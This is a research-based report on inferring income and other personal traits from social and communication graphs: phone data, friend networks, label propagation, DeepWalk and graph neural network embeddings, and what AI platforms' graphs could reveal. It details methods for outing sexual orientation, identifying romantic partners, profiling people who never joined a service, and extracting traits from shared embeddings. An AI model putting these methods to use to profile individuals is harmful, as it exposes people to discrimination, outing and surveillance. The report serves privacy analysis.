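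A guess based on phone data may also miss recent changes in someone's life. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*, examined a randomised trial of cash payments in Togo. Surveys found that the payments improved food security, mental health and people's view of their own economic status. The phone-based predictions had captured poverty before the payments, but on their own they mostly failed to detect a significant improvement afterwards.

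A model loses more accuracy when used in another country than when it ages. *Estimating economic characteristics with phone data* (Blumenstock, 2018), the source of the Rwanda and Afghanistan transfer test above, gives an example of why. In many countries, people save money by ringing someone and hanging up before the other person answers, as a request to be called back. The person who receives the call is often the richer of the two. In a country without this custom, the pattern would mislead a model that had learned to use it to estimate wealth.

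### When a weak guess is enough

The phone company in our example can't tell whether a particular customer is wealthy, but it can still make money from the score. Suppose it has 10 million customers with the same pattern and can afford to send an offer to 1 million. It would reach about 250,000 wealthy people by picking at random and about 350,000, or 1.4 times as many, by picking the top tenth by score. Most of the people it contacts still wouldn't be wealthy. In the Mexican credit card trial, the top tenth outperformed the average recipient by a similar factor.

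Lenders may not need to estimate wealth at all. According to Blumenstock, companies already build credit scores from phone data with almost the same methods, training their models on applicants who did or didn't repay a loan. Doyle, Herga and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting complex user behavior from CDR based social networks*, tried to predict which of a phone company's 500,000 customers would stop paying their bills. They computed more than 6,000 features from three months of records. None had a correlation with default stronger than about 0.12, so even the strongest accounted for little more than 1 percent of the variation. The features gave much better predictions in combination, and the most useful ones counted how many different people a customer contacted around Christmas and New Year's Eve.

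The best case for using a weak guess comes from aid. In 2020, Togo's government wanted to extend its emergency cash programme, Novissi, to the rural poor. It had no register of household incomes, its last census was from 2011, and it couldn't send interviewers to every home during a pandemic. Aiken and colleagues used satellite-based estimates to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, and phone records to find the poorest subscribers within them.

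The programme had enough money for 29 percent of the people who registered in those cantons. In the team's simulations, the phone model had an AUC of 0.70 and missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent of subscribers. The other methods the government could have used would have missed 59 to 78 percent. These figures compare one estimate with another, because the phone survey couldn't measure consumption directly and used a proxy means test to decide who counted as poor.

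A programme in Bangladesh had a less accurate phone model and a better alternative to it. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding the poorest 21 percent of households in part of the Cox's Bazar district. The phone model had an AUC of 0.61, almost the same as in our example of ten groups. About 32 percent of the households it selected were among the poorest 21 percent. That share was 21 percent for a random draw, 26 percent when communities chose the recipients and 52 percent for a proxy means test.

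The proxy means test is more accurate, but someone has to visit every household. For a programme with 5 million dollars and 100,000 households to check, the researchers estimated that the test would cost about 178,000 dollars and the phone method 47,000. They then estimated how much good the remaining money would do, treating a dollar as more valuable to a poorer household. In Bangladesh, the test achieved 58.5 percent of the benefit of perfect targeting and the phone method 45.1 percent. In Togo, where there were more households to check and each visit cost more, the phone method did slightly better, at 68.1 percent to the test's 65.7. The Togo figures leave out households without a matching phone number, which makes the phone method look better than it is.

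The researchers estimate that the phone method would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes worldwide, mainly those with little money for each household they have to check. If a government in that position refused to use phone data, it would have to spend more of the budget on interviews or miss more of the poor.

The same efficiency makes the method a privacy concern. In Togo, the team trained the model on survey answers from several thousand people and then estimated the wealth of every subscriber on the country's two mobile networks, at almost no cost for each additional person.

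### Who bears the errors

Two programmes with the same AUC can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what a wrong guess leads to. An advertiser that wrongly guesses someone is rich wastes a text message, but a lender may deny an applicant a loan after wrongly judging them a bad risk. In an aid programme, poor people misclassified as better off may miss out on aid.

A model can misjudge some kinds of people more often than others. Among households in Bangladesh with the same level of consumption, Aiken and colleagues found that the phone method was less likely to select those that made more calls and sent more texts, and those whose neighbours knew them better. The second effect was small, about 3 percentage points for a typical difference in how well neighbours knew a household. But it suggests that poor people with many social ties are somewhat more likely to be missed, as we would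 expect from a method that treats a busy network as a sign of wealth.

The Togo team checked whether their model systematically ranked some groups as richer or poorer than they were, and found only small differences by sex, ethnicity, religion and age. However, the check covered only people with phones, and nobody could receive Novissi payments without access to one. In rural areas, 71 percent of men and 33 percent of women had their own phone, according to the 2018–2019 survey. The programme could therefore be much harder for women to reach even if the model ranked men and women equally well.

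## Inference from the known traits of contacts

An analyst who knows what some of a person's contacts earn can rely on homophily instead of treating a busy network as a sign of wealth. The analyst still has to decide how much to infer about the person from a few contacts' incomes.

### From a vote to a probability

The simplest rule is a majority vote among the contacts whose income is known. If two of Ana's three contacts, Ben and Carla, are high earners and the third, Dan, is a low earner, the rule classifies her as a high earner.

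A majority vote among a person's contacts gives the same answer whether the split is two to one or twenty to ten, although the second is much stronger evidence. Fixman, Berenstein and colleagues designed a Bayesian method to account for this difference in *Inference of Socioeconomic Status in a Communication Graph* (2016). They used matched phone and bank records for about 2 million people in Mexico, and drew the line between low and high income at 6,300 pesos a month, or about 340 dollars.

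The method counts a person's outgoing calls to high earners (H) and to low earners (L). It then describes the chance that the person is a high earner with a beta distribution:

chance of high income ~ Beta(H + 1, L + 1)

This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and it is higher where the chance is more plausible. With no calls the curve is flat. Calls to high earners push it towards 1, calls to low earners push it towards 0, and it gets narrower as the calls add up. (The formula in the paper has the two counts the other way round, which would give the chance of low income.)

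The method uses the curve's 5th percentile, the value with 95 percent of the curve above it, rather than the average. If that value is over a threshold, the method classifies the person as a high earner. Fixman and colleagues got their best accuracy with a threshold of 0.4.

| Calls to high earners | Calls to low earners | Average | 5th percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Low |
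| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Low |
| 20 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.51 | High |
| 20 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.87 | High |

If Ana called each of her contacts once, she is in the second row, and the method classifies her as a low earner, whereas the majority vote classified her as a high earner. Someone with ten times as many calls in the same proportions easily passes the threshold for high income. Even a person who never calls low earners needs at least three calls to high earners to pass it. The "low income" group therefore includes everyone for whom the method has very little data, which would be unfair if a lender used the result.

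The Bayesian method classified 71 percent of people correctly, and the majority vote classified 66 percent correctly. In the later comparison by some of the same researchers, the gap was only about one percentage point, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing the contacts' incomes, not from the choice of statistical method. When Fixman and colleagues tried to sort people into five income bands instead of two, the AUC for each band was between 0.63 and 0.69, and the middle band was the hardest to identify.

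One weakness of the method is that it counts calls rather than people. If Ana called Ben twenty times and nobody else, she would be in the last row of the table, with a score of 0.87 based on one friend's income. The curve also describes the share of her calls that go to high earners, so it is evidence of her own income only to the extent that people tend to call people with similar incomes.

### How strongly people sort by income

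In *Socioeconomic correlations and stratification in social-communication networks*, Leo, Fleury and colleagues (2016) measured this sorting in Mexico, using matched phone and bank records for 992,538 people with nearly 2 million ties between them. They ranked people by average monthly card purchases, which had a correlation of 0.76 with income among those for whom the bank knew both figures. They then divided the ranking into nine classes that each accounted for a ninth of all spending, so the richest class had the fewest members.

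The team estimated what chance alone would produce by shuffling the ties at random while keeping each person's number of contacts the same. The richest class had about 2.25 times as many ties among its own members in the real network as in the shuffled ones. The very richest people were about eight times as densely connected to one another as expected by chance. People in the middle and upper-middle classes had more ties to the classes above them than to those below.

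One rich contact is weak evidence that someone is rich, even though rich people have 2.25 times as many rich contacts as expected by chance. If, by chance, 4 percent of a rich person's contacts would be in the richest class, the actual share would be 9 percent, and the other 91 percent would be in other classes.

Leo and colleagues also found that the number of contacts and wealth were only very weakly correlated, which seems to conflict with the Mexican credit-limit study. But the two networks differ, because Leo and colleagues counted only contacts who were clients of the same bank, which left out most of a person's contacts. Their result shows that contacts' wealth can help an analyst infer a person's wealth even when the number of contacts is almost no help.

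*Unified framework for measuring segregation* (2026) found a similar divide in the United States, where Facebook users with incomes more than five times the poverty line were segregated from everyone else. The study separated the effect of where people live from the effect of whom they befriend. For income, as for race and education, segregation in friendships was two to three times as strong as segregation by place on a traditional measure. A person's friends can therefore reveal things about their income that their neighbourhood doesn't. The researchers inferred these patterns from census data and friendship totals between zip code areas, which is less direct evidence than the Mexican records.

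### Friends of friends

Direct contacts are a poor guide to some traits. Most people have friends of both genders, so the most common gender among Ana's friends is weak evidence of her own. Altenburger and Ugander (2018) showed in *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* that the genders of her friends' other friends can be better evidence.

In a hypothetical college with equal numbers of women and men, half the students of each gender have friends who are 80 percent women, and the other half have friends who are 80 percent men. On average, a woman's friends are half women and half men, and so are a man's, so friends' genders don't help infer a student's own. But 80 percent of a woman's friends are people who mostly befriend women, because the other students have few female friends. Her friends' other friends are therefore 68 percent women (0.8 × 0.8 +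 0.2 × 0.2).

Altenburger and Ugander call these strong individual preferences monophily. In an earlier draft, *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender* (2017), they found monophily in the 2005 Facebook networks of all 97 US colleges they studied. At Amherst College, 55 percent of women's friendships were with women and 51 percent of men's were with men, close to what chance would produce. Predicting a student's gender by a vote among their friends had little success there, and methods based on friends of friends did better. The same was true across the colleges when they revealed the gender of half the students and predicted the rest. In simulated networks with monophily but no homophily, votes among friends were no better than guessing, while methods based on friends of friends still worked.

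One of the successful methods learns what a friendship with each particular person implies. If Ana is friends with Ben, and most of Ben's friends with known gender are women, the method will guess that Ana is a woman too, even if Ben keeps his own gender secret.

The researchers didn't test income, but it could follow a similar pattern. A private tutor may earn little but have mostly wealthy clients. A vote would count the tutor as evidence that a family is poor, even though the tutor's other clients would suggest that it is rich.

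### Sexual orientation and partners

A person's list of friends can also reveal traits that are more dangerous to disclose than income. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from their university and predicted whether a man was gay from the share of his friends who identified as gay men (Marcus, 2009, *'Too much information'*). On average, gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men, according to FlowingData.

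The students trained their program on 1,544 men who identified as straight, 33 as gay and 21 as bisexual. They then ran it on men who hadn't stated an orientation. According to DaniWeb, it picked out all ten men the students already knew to be gay, but it was less successful with gay women and bisexual people.

Those ten correct answers don't show how many straight men the program misclassified, and the students couldn't check all its predictions, as Lafsky (2009) points out in *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users*. False alarms matter a lot when a trait is rare, and only 2 percent of the men in the training data said they were gay. If a program flagged all 20 gay men in a group of 1,000 but also flagged 5 percent of the others, 49 of the 69 men it flagged wouldn't be gay. In a country that punishes homosexuality, all 69 could be in danger.

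The evidence on sexual orientation is also thin. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (2018), a systematic review, found only seven studies that inferred it from digital traces, and two of them used network data.

In some cases, ties alone can reveal personal information, without any labels. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) studied about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a spouse or partner. They hid the partner's identity and tried to infer it from the ties among each user's friends. Each user had at least 50 friends, so a random guess would be right at most 2 percent of the time.

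Picking the friend with the most mutual friends correctly identified the partner of 24.7 percent of users. This method often fails because people also share many friends with colleagues and former classmates. A partner is more likely to know people from separate parts of someone's life, so Backstrom and Kleinberg devised a measure they call dispersion. For each of a user's friends, it counts the pairs of mutual friends who aren't friends with each other and have no friend in common among the user's other friends.

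Suppose Maria and her husband have four mutual friends: two of her colleagues, who know each other, and two of her cousins, who also know each other. The colleagues don't know the cousins, so four pairs of mutual friends are unconnected and the dispersion is 4. Maria has six mutual friends with a woman at her office, but they all work there and know each other, so the dispersion is 0. Maria's husband therefore ranks above the woman by dispersion, though he would rank below her by number of mutual friends.

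A refined version of the measure ranked the partner first for 50.6 percent of users. The figure was 60.7 percent for married people and 34.4 percent for those who listed themselves as "in a relationship". Combining network measures with data on messages, photos and profile views raised the overall figure to 70.5 percent. People whose tie to their partner had high dispersion were also less likely to become single over the next 60 days.

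Working out whether someone has a partner at all is much harder. Predictions from network features were correct for 61.6 percent of users, compared with 59.8 percent for guessing that everyone has a partner. Single people also have friends or relatives who know people from several parts of their lives.

### People who never joined

Staying off a service doesn't prevent this kind of inference. When members upload their address books, the operator learns which people without accounts they know. To test whether an operator could infer such people's traits, Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, went back through the growth of Friendster, a defunct social network. He used what members had disclosed to predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people without an account.

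The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each effect strengthened the other. This is probably because the operator can see a non-member's tie to a contact only if that contact has joined and shared their list. If a quarter of a non-member's contacts have joined and 40 percent of those share their lists, the operator can see 10 percent of that person's ties. Doubling either share raises this to 20 percent, and doubling both raises it to 40 percent.

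An operator can also infer some of the ties between non-members. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, trained a model to predict whether two non-members know each other when both are contacts of the same member. They used only the ties among members and members' email contacts with non-members.

None of this proves that companies build such profiles. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* quotes Garcia's view that they could, but no evidence from him that they do. Still, opting out alone gives people limited protection, because their details remain in their friends' address books.

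### How many labels are enough

A vote needs at least one contact with a known trait. If labels are spread at random, the chance of having one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of people with labels and k is the number of contacts:

| Share of people with labels | 5 contacts | 25 contacts | 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99% | over 99% |

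The average user in the credit-limit study had fewer than five contacts, compared with about 24 in the full 21-month phone network from which Leo and colleagues drew their data. A longer record therefore connects the same labeled people to more users. Including friends of friends does too, since someone with a handful of contacts may have a hundred people two steps away.

One labeled contact makes a guess possible but not reliable. Suppose each contact has a 60 percent chance of being in the same income group as Ana, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right 60 percent of the time with one labeled contact, 68 percent with five and 85 percent with 25. Real contacts influence and resemble each other, so the gain from adding more would probably be smaller. Accuracy rises gradually, with no threshold share of labels at which everyone else suddenly loses their privacy.

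In real data, the people whose traits are known also cluster. The people with bank data in the study by Leo and colleagues made up about 1.2 percent of the phone network. If they had been scattered at random, each would have had about 0.3 contacts with bank data on average, but they had about four. The way the companies matched their customers may explain part of this. Clustering generally makes it easier to guess the traits of people near those with known traits, but it leaves more people elsewhere with no such contact.

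A majority vote has no labeled contacts to count for those people. The version that Altenburger and Ugander used assigns them each label's proportion among all labeled people, so they all get the same score.

Label propagation gets around the problem by passing guesses from contact to contact. Each person without a label gets the average of their contacts' scores, and the calculation repeats until the scores stop changing. Suppose we know that, in our graph of twelve people, Ben and Carla are high earners (a score of 1) and Kim is a low earner (0). The scores settle at 0.89 for Ana, 0.67 for Dan, 0.44 for Iris and 0.22 for both Jon and Leo. Dan, Iris and Leo get scores even though none of their contacts has a label. But the scores for Dan and Iris reflect little more than their distance from Ben and Carla and from Kim.

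In *Predicting Social Status via Social Networks*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2016) applied a version of this method to 3.4 million users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Their model learned how much weight to give each tie based on features such as the number of common friends. Only about 0.3 percent of users had labels for university and occupation, and 2 percent had labels for region.

| Trait | Number of groups | Correct | Average across groups | Random guess |
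|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 158 | 24.5% | 19.9% | 0.6% |
| Occupation | 7 | 39.9% | 28.7% | 14.3% |
| Region | 34 | 76.0% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

The fourth column counts every group equally, so a method can't score well by always guessing the largest one. On this measure, even very sparse labels were enough to infer a good deal about where people lived and studied. Occupation, the trait closest to income, was harder to infer, though the results were still about twice as good as random guessing.

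The test covered only users whose identity Weibo had verified, because only they had reliable labels. Fu and colleagues note that these users are mostly influential and popular. Traits may well be harder to infer for ordinary users who have few ties and are far from any labeled user in the graph.

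## Machine-learned positions

Unlike label propagation, which combines ties and labels in one calculation, an embedding method uses them in separate steps. An algorithm first computes coordinates for everyone from the ties alone. A much simpler model then learns to predict income from those coordinates, using the people whose incomes are known. Because the first step uses no labels, the same coordinates can later help someone guess religion, education or health.

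### DeepWalk step by step

DeepWalk, the random-walk method described earlier, starts by giving everyone a list of random numbers. It then takes a fixed number of walks from each person, 80 in the main tests by Perozzi and colleagues. At every stop on a walk, it adjusts that person's numbers so that they predict slightly better which people appear within a few places before or after.

Suppose a walk runs Dan, Ana, Carla, Gita, Carla, and the algorithm looks two places in each direction. At Ana's stop, it adjusts her numbers to make Dan, Carla and Gita more likely, and then it moves on to Carla. Over all the stops, it tries to minimise the sum of

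−log Pr(u₁, u₂, … | Φ(v))

where Φ(v) is the list of numbers for the person v at the stop, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the people nearby in the walk.

Eva and Finn have no tie to each other, so they never appear side by side in a walk. But every walk from either of them goes through Ben, so the same people appear near both. Numbers that predict those people well for Eva also predict them well for Finn, and the two end up with similar lists.

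DeepWalk puts people at the ends of a branching tree and predicts the path to each one, fork by fork, because comparing every possible person at every stop would take far too long in a large graph. For 17 million people, each path has about 24 forks.

The second step can be a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's numbers into a probability. Suppose everyone has two numbers, and the model has learned the weights 3 and −1 from people with known incomes. If Ana's numbers are 0.6 and 0.2, her total is 1.6, which corresponds to an 83 percent chance of a high income. If Leo's are −0.8 and 0.3, his total is −2.7 and his chance is 6 percent. Real embeddings often have 128 numbers per person, but the calculation is the same.

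Perozzi and colleagues compared this method with a weighted vote among a person's contacts, using each to predict people's interests, such as the topics of their blogs. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of guesses that are right with the share of true labels found. A perfect score is 100.

| Network | People with labels | DeepWalk | Vote among contacts | Always guessing the commonest labels |
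|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | 10% | 36.0 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Flickr | 1% | 32.4 | 17.7 | 16.3 |
| YouTube | 1% | 38.0 | 26.8 | 24.9 |

With so few labels, the vote was hardly better than always guessing the most common interests, and DeepWalk clearly beat both. On BlogCatalog, DeepWalk with labels for 20 percent of people did better than the vote with labels for 90 percent. An analyst with coordinates can therefore use far fewer labels than one who relies on direct contacts.

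### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network passes information between neighbours, and it can use people's traits as well as their ties. Each person starts with a list of known facts, such as age or type of phone contract. In every round, the network combines a person's list with those of their contacts. Song and Palanisamy (2026), in *Taipan*, give the general formula, which in words is:

new list for a person = UPDATE(their old list, AGGREGATE(their contacts' old lists))

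AGGREGATE might take an average, and UPDATE is a small calculation whose weights the network learns from labeled examples. After two rounds, a person's list also contains information from their contacts' contacts.

This works even if the only known fact is each person's degree. Ana and Jon both have degree 3, so their lists start out the same. After one round, Ana's list also contains the average degree of her contacts, which is 3.3, while Jon's contains 1.3. The network can now distinguish their positions. It could also recognise a position like Ana's anywhere in the graph, which DeepWalk can't do because it is a community-based method.

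Adding more rounds of averaging can make predictions worse. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, found that networks with more than eight rounds lost all their predictive power on graphs of scientific papers, because so much averaging made the papers look alike.

### The population of the Netherlands

Pial and colleagues chose DeepWalk for their work on the Dutch population because it is simple, works on very large graphs and isn't tied to one task. Their graph had about 17 million people and 1.4 billion ties in 2018. The average person had about 82 ties, so the total apparently includes each tie twice, once for each person.

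There are five kinds of tie. Family ties extend to first cousins, and household ties connect everyone at the same address. Neighbours are the people at the ten nearest addresses and a limited number of others within 200 metres. Colleagues share an employer, limited to the 100 who live closest. Classmates are in the same year and on the same track or level at the same school.

In ordinary DeepWalk, a walk that reaches someone's sister is as likely to continue to one of her colleagues as to her husband. Pial and colleagues thought this would blur the closer relationships, so they gave each walk an 80 percent chance of keeping to the same kind of tie and otherwise had it choose a kind at random. They also inserted a marker between consecutive people in the walk to show how they were tied. Coordinates made with these markers were better than those made without them at predicting all 13 traits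 and events tested.

They then trained small neural networks on 70 percent of the people with known values, used 10 percent to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20 percent. For gross income, they had about 190,000 people. The table gives R² over persons:

| Outcome | Coordinates from 2016 | Coordinates from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income, 2022 | 0.261 | 0.258 |
| Gross income, 2023 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
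| Retirement pension income, 2022 | 0.277 | 0.253 |
| Social security benefits, 2022 | 0.175 | 0.206 |
| Employer's mandatory pension contribution, 2022 | 0.099 | 0.113 |

An R² of 0.26 is a real signal but allows only a rough guess at one person's income. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error is still 86 percent as large as if we guessed the average for everyone.

Other traits were much easier or harder to predict. The AUC was above 0.8 for identifying as Turkish, which Pial and colleagues attribute to close-knit communities in the family and neighbourhood ties. It was about 0.5, no better than guessing, for taking medication for anxiety or depression. Both results come from surveys of roughly 5,000 people, so sample size doesn't explain the difference, though a larger survey might reveal a weak link with medication. To check the method, the researchers also tested whether it could distinguish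 twins from unrelated pairs. The AUC was 0.99, as expected, since twins have a direct family tie.

A person's ties can therefore reveal their ethnic background but little or nothing about their mental health. Because a test on one trait is weak evidence about another, a company that finds it can't infer illness from its graph shouldn't conclude that the graph is harmless.

Surprisingly, coordinates from the 2016 graph predicted 2022 incomes as well as coordinates from the 2020 graph did. Pial and colleagues leave open whether people's ties changed too little in four years to matter or the method missed the changes. Income is also fairly stable for many people, and ties to relatives and former neighbours may reflect lasting advantages.

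This test used an old graph but trained the model on other people's incomes from the year being predicted. Someone who keeps an old copy of a graph could do the same by obtaining current incomes for a few of the people in it, so deleting recent ties may not offer much protection. However, phone contacts may change faster than family and neighbours, and an old graph contains no ties for people who joined later.

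The separate coordinate systems make it harder to reuse an old model. Pial and colleagues used people present in both years to fit formulas that translate each later year's coordinates into those of 2009. The translation preserved only part of the structure. The similarity between two people's coordinates before translation had a correlation of just over 0.5 with their similarity afterward.

### Education and voting

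In many countries, how someone votes is more sensitive than their income. In *Population-Scale Network Embeddings Expose Educational Divides*, Lüken, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues used the same Dutch registers to predict who had voted for a right-wing populist party in the 2023 parliamentary election. They linked embeddings to the survey answers of about 6,000 people.

Embeddings alone predicted the vote better than chance, but their AUC was 0.09 lower than that of models based on personal characteristics such as education, income, personality and trust in the government. Adding embeddings to those characteristics made the predictions slightly worse on average, though it raised the AUC by 0.011 with the best embeddings and the best type of model. Someone who already knows this much about a person learns almost nothing about their vote from the register ties. The ties could be more useful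 to a platform operator, who may know much less.

Lüken and colleagues also investigated what information the embeddings contained. The numbers in the original embeddings overlap heavily, so they converted them into a new set in which each number represents a more distinct part of the network. In the model that combined embeddings with personal characteristics, one of the new numbers was the second most important predictor, after trust in the government.

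To find out what this number represented, the team calculated how much it contributed to the similarity between the two people in each tie. Ties between university classmates and ties between vocational classmates stood out in opposite directions. University graduates tended to have ties with people who were also less likely to vote populist, while people with vocational qualifications tended to have ties with others who were more likely to. The embedding had partly captured education, although the algorithm's input did not include anyone's level of education. The pattern was much less related to income, and its strength around a person had a correlation of only 0.08 with their income rank, or 0.17 when the second-best embeddings were used.

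Lüken and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions weren't good enough to fill in the votes of the whole population. The survey also underrepresented right-wing populist voters. About 18 percent of respondents reported voting for such a party, compared with 31 percent in the official results.

### What a register tie already contains

The Dutch results are a poor guide to what the same method could do with messages. Colleagues in the register share an employer, and people at the same employer often have related pay. A tie between neighbours gives information about house prices, and a tie between classmates gives information about their level of education. A record that Ana messaged Ben contains none of this. The registers also cover the entire population, while a platform has data only on the contacts that go through it.

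Age may account for some of the result too. Classmates are usually about the same age, and income depends heavily on age. Pial and colleagues compared each of their embeddings only with the others, so we don't know how much better the embeddings predicted income than a guess based on age and postcode.

Messages could also reveal more than register ties in some respects. Lüken and colleagues point out that people choose whom to follow on social media, whereas register ties come from shared settings such as schools and workplaces. Chosen contacts may be a better guide to someone's opinions. They may also be a better guide to income, since Facebook friendships in the United States were more segregated by income than neighbourhoods were. The R² for a messaging graph could therefore be above or below 0.26.

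### Embeddings that leave the company

Outside researchers can use Lüken and colleagues' embeddings only through Statistics Netherlands and with the team's consent. By contrast, *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) reports that companies frequently share embeddings with outside service providers, and that people often regard embeddings as private because nobody can read them.

Beková and Alves found that embeddings of film descriptions weren't anonymous just because people couldn't read them. They knew which language model had produced the embeddings, so they ran film titles through it and compared the results with the descriptions' embeddings to find the closest match. When the original text had included the title, the right film usually came first or near the top of a list of 5,000.

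An attacker who has everyone's embeddings and knows the true traits of some people can train a classifier to infer the traits of the rest, just as an analyst inside the company would. Duddu and colleagues did this in 2020 with DeepWalk and the related method node2vec. They inferred which of 18 locations users of the music service LastFM came from, with F1 scores of up to 0.65 for DeepWalk and 0.83 for node2vec. For the gender of Facebook users, the best score was only 0.61. DeepWalk gives friends similar embeddings, so this result fits the earlier evidence that direct friends are a poor guide to gender.

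More recent tests have mostly used recommender systems, which learn embeddings from what people watch or buy. These embeddings come from ties between people and products rather than between people, but they raise the same question about sharing. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trained three common recommenders on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and tried to recover users' gender from the embeddings. It used balanced accuracy, which counts each gender equally, so guessing scores 50 percent.

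| Ratings | Users | Balanced accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 1,000 | 63–66% |
| 1 million | about 6,000 | 71–76% |

The recommenders learned something about gender from film ratings alone, and gender was easier to recover from the larger dataset. Occupation was much harder to recover. If we treat the study's combined scores as simple averages, the attack on the larger dataset scored about 64 to 68 percent for age but only 10 to 12 percent for occupation. Because there are many occupations, this may still be better than guessing, but it is weak evidence that such embeddings reveal economic status.

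Yu and colleagues also developed a way to remove chosen traits from finished embeddings. On the larger dataset, it lowered the score for gender to between 47 and 53 percent, with little loss in recommendation quality. But the company has to know in advance which traits to remove, and the treated embeddings may still reveal others. According to *FedAU2* (2025), federated learning, which keeps raw data on users' devices during training, doesn't prevent the inference either.

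Embeddings are also becoming easier to search. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) split user embeddings into separate patterns of behaviour and had a language model name each pattern from the histories of a few example users. An analyst can then describe a group in plain language and get a list of the users who fit best, without labels for any of them. The Amazon team's synthetic test data included patterns such as "dog lover" and "new parent". The team worked with customer behaviour, not contact graphs. Naming the patterns still requires some users' histories, so someone who had stolen only the embeddings couldn't do it, but a business partner with a small sample of customer records might.

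### Language models as graph readers

Someone could also describe the graph in words to a large language model and ask it to guess a person's traits, instead of training an embedding. This works badly for a bare interaction graph. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) tested models on graphs whose nodes were labeled only with ID numbers. Without further training, the models sorted nodes into groups about as well as random guessing. Training them on such graphs greatly improved their ability to predict missing ties, but not to sort nodes.

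Language models do much better when each node comes with text, but the improvement often comes from the text rather than from the node's position in the graph. In *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025), models given only a node's description did as well as models also given information about the ties around it.

Size is another obstacle. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, concludes that describing a graph in text works for small graphs but less well for large or intricate ones. In *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues used a network of products with about 61 ties each, and descriptions of everything within two steps of a product were too long for the model. The average person in the Dutch network has even more ties.

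The team got around the limit by letting the model write and run short programs that looked up only what it needed. On the product network, this method put 82.7 percent of products in the right category, compared with 70.4 percent for label propagation and 70.0 percent for a model given only the product's own text.

The results for people were weaker. On data from Reddit, the best method sorted users into two groups with 61.8 percent accuracy, compared with 52.8 percent for always choosing the larger group. On Instagram, no language model method got above 56.4 percent, while always choosing the larger group was right 65.1 percent of the time.

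These experiments mainly used o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and newer models may well do better. A model that can write and run code can also run DeepWalk or train a graph neural network on the graph instead of reading it directly. Language models could make these methods available to people who lack the skills to use them, though accuracy would still depend on the ties and labels those people have.

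## Which graphs AI platforms hold and how much carries over

The accuracy figures so far come from studies using data from phone companies, social networks, surveys and government registers. None of them inferred AI platform users' incomes from the platform's own graph, so any accuracy figure for such a graph is an extrapolation. How far the results carry over depends on what the platform records.

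### What the graph has to contain

The graph has to contain enough of each person's ties. Suppose one person has 100 contacts, another has 50, and the operator has the same chance of recording each tie. The operator guesses that the person with more recorded ties is better connected, and picks at random if the numbers are equal. The table shows how often the operator would be right for this pair, and for a pair with four contacts and two.

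| Share of ties recorded | 100 contacts or 50 | 4 contacts or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 51% |
| 10% | 91% | 58% |
| 50% | over 99% | 77% |

An operator that records a tenth of all ties can therefore compare people with large circles quite well, but can hardly compare those with a handful of contacts. In practice, the missing ties are also spread unevenly across people. If an app is popular with students, a student will look better connected than a pensioner who knows just as many people.

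The ties also have to reflect real relationships. Following someone takes less effort than a phone call, which takes up two people's time, and an address book can still list a plumber from ten years ago. Follows may relate to wealth differently than calls do, if they relate to it at all, so a model trained on phone records would probably need retraining. Blumenstock's models lost most of their accuracy even when moved from one country's phone network to another's.

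The method requires the nodes to be people, and Luo and colleagues removed call centres and similar lines before calculating CI. On an AI platform, many nodes may be programs, which have no income to infer.

The inference also requires known incomes for at least some users, which is probably the easiest condition for an AI company to meet. As with phone data, a survey of one or two thousand users might be enough to start with. The company may also already have clues about income. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, lists payment information and transaction history among the data the company collects, and the plan someone pays for is a rough guide to what they can afford.

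Finally, users have to differ enough in wealth. It would be hard to rank the users of a platform for well-paid programmers, just as it was hard to rank people within Haiti's poorest third.

### One-to-one chat

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Someone who uses it only to chat with the assistant has a single tie, to the assistant. If all twelve people in our graph did this and the company recorded no other contacts, the graph would be a star, with the assistant in the middle and a line to each person.

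A user's position in a star reveals nothing about them. All twelve people have degree 1, belong to shell 1 and get the same PageRank. Their CI scores are all zero because the formula multiplies by the number of contacts minus one. Swapping any two users leaves every tie intact, so they are structurally equivalent, like Eva and Finn, and any calculation based only on the ties must give them the same result. DeepWalk would give them slightly different coordinates, but only because it starts from random numbers and takes random walks.

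Other users' incomes don't help infer a person's income either. Each user's only contact is the assistant, which has no income. Every other user is two steps away, so averaging over friends of friends gives each person roughly the average for the whole platform.

The operator still has metadata about each chat, such as its time and length, which might differ between rich and poor users. But this metadata describes users' habits, not their position in a graph, and another measure of habits, counts of calls and texts, was only slightly better than guessing at telling high earners from low earners.

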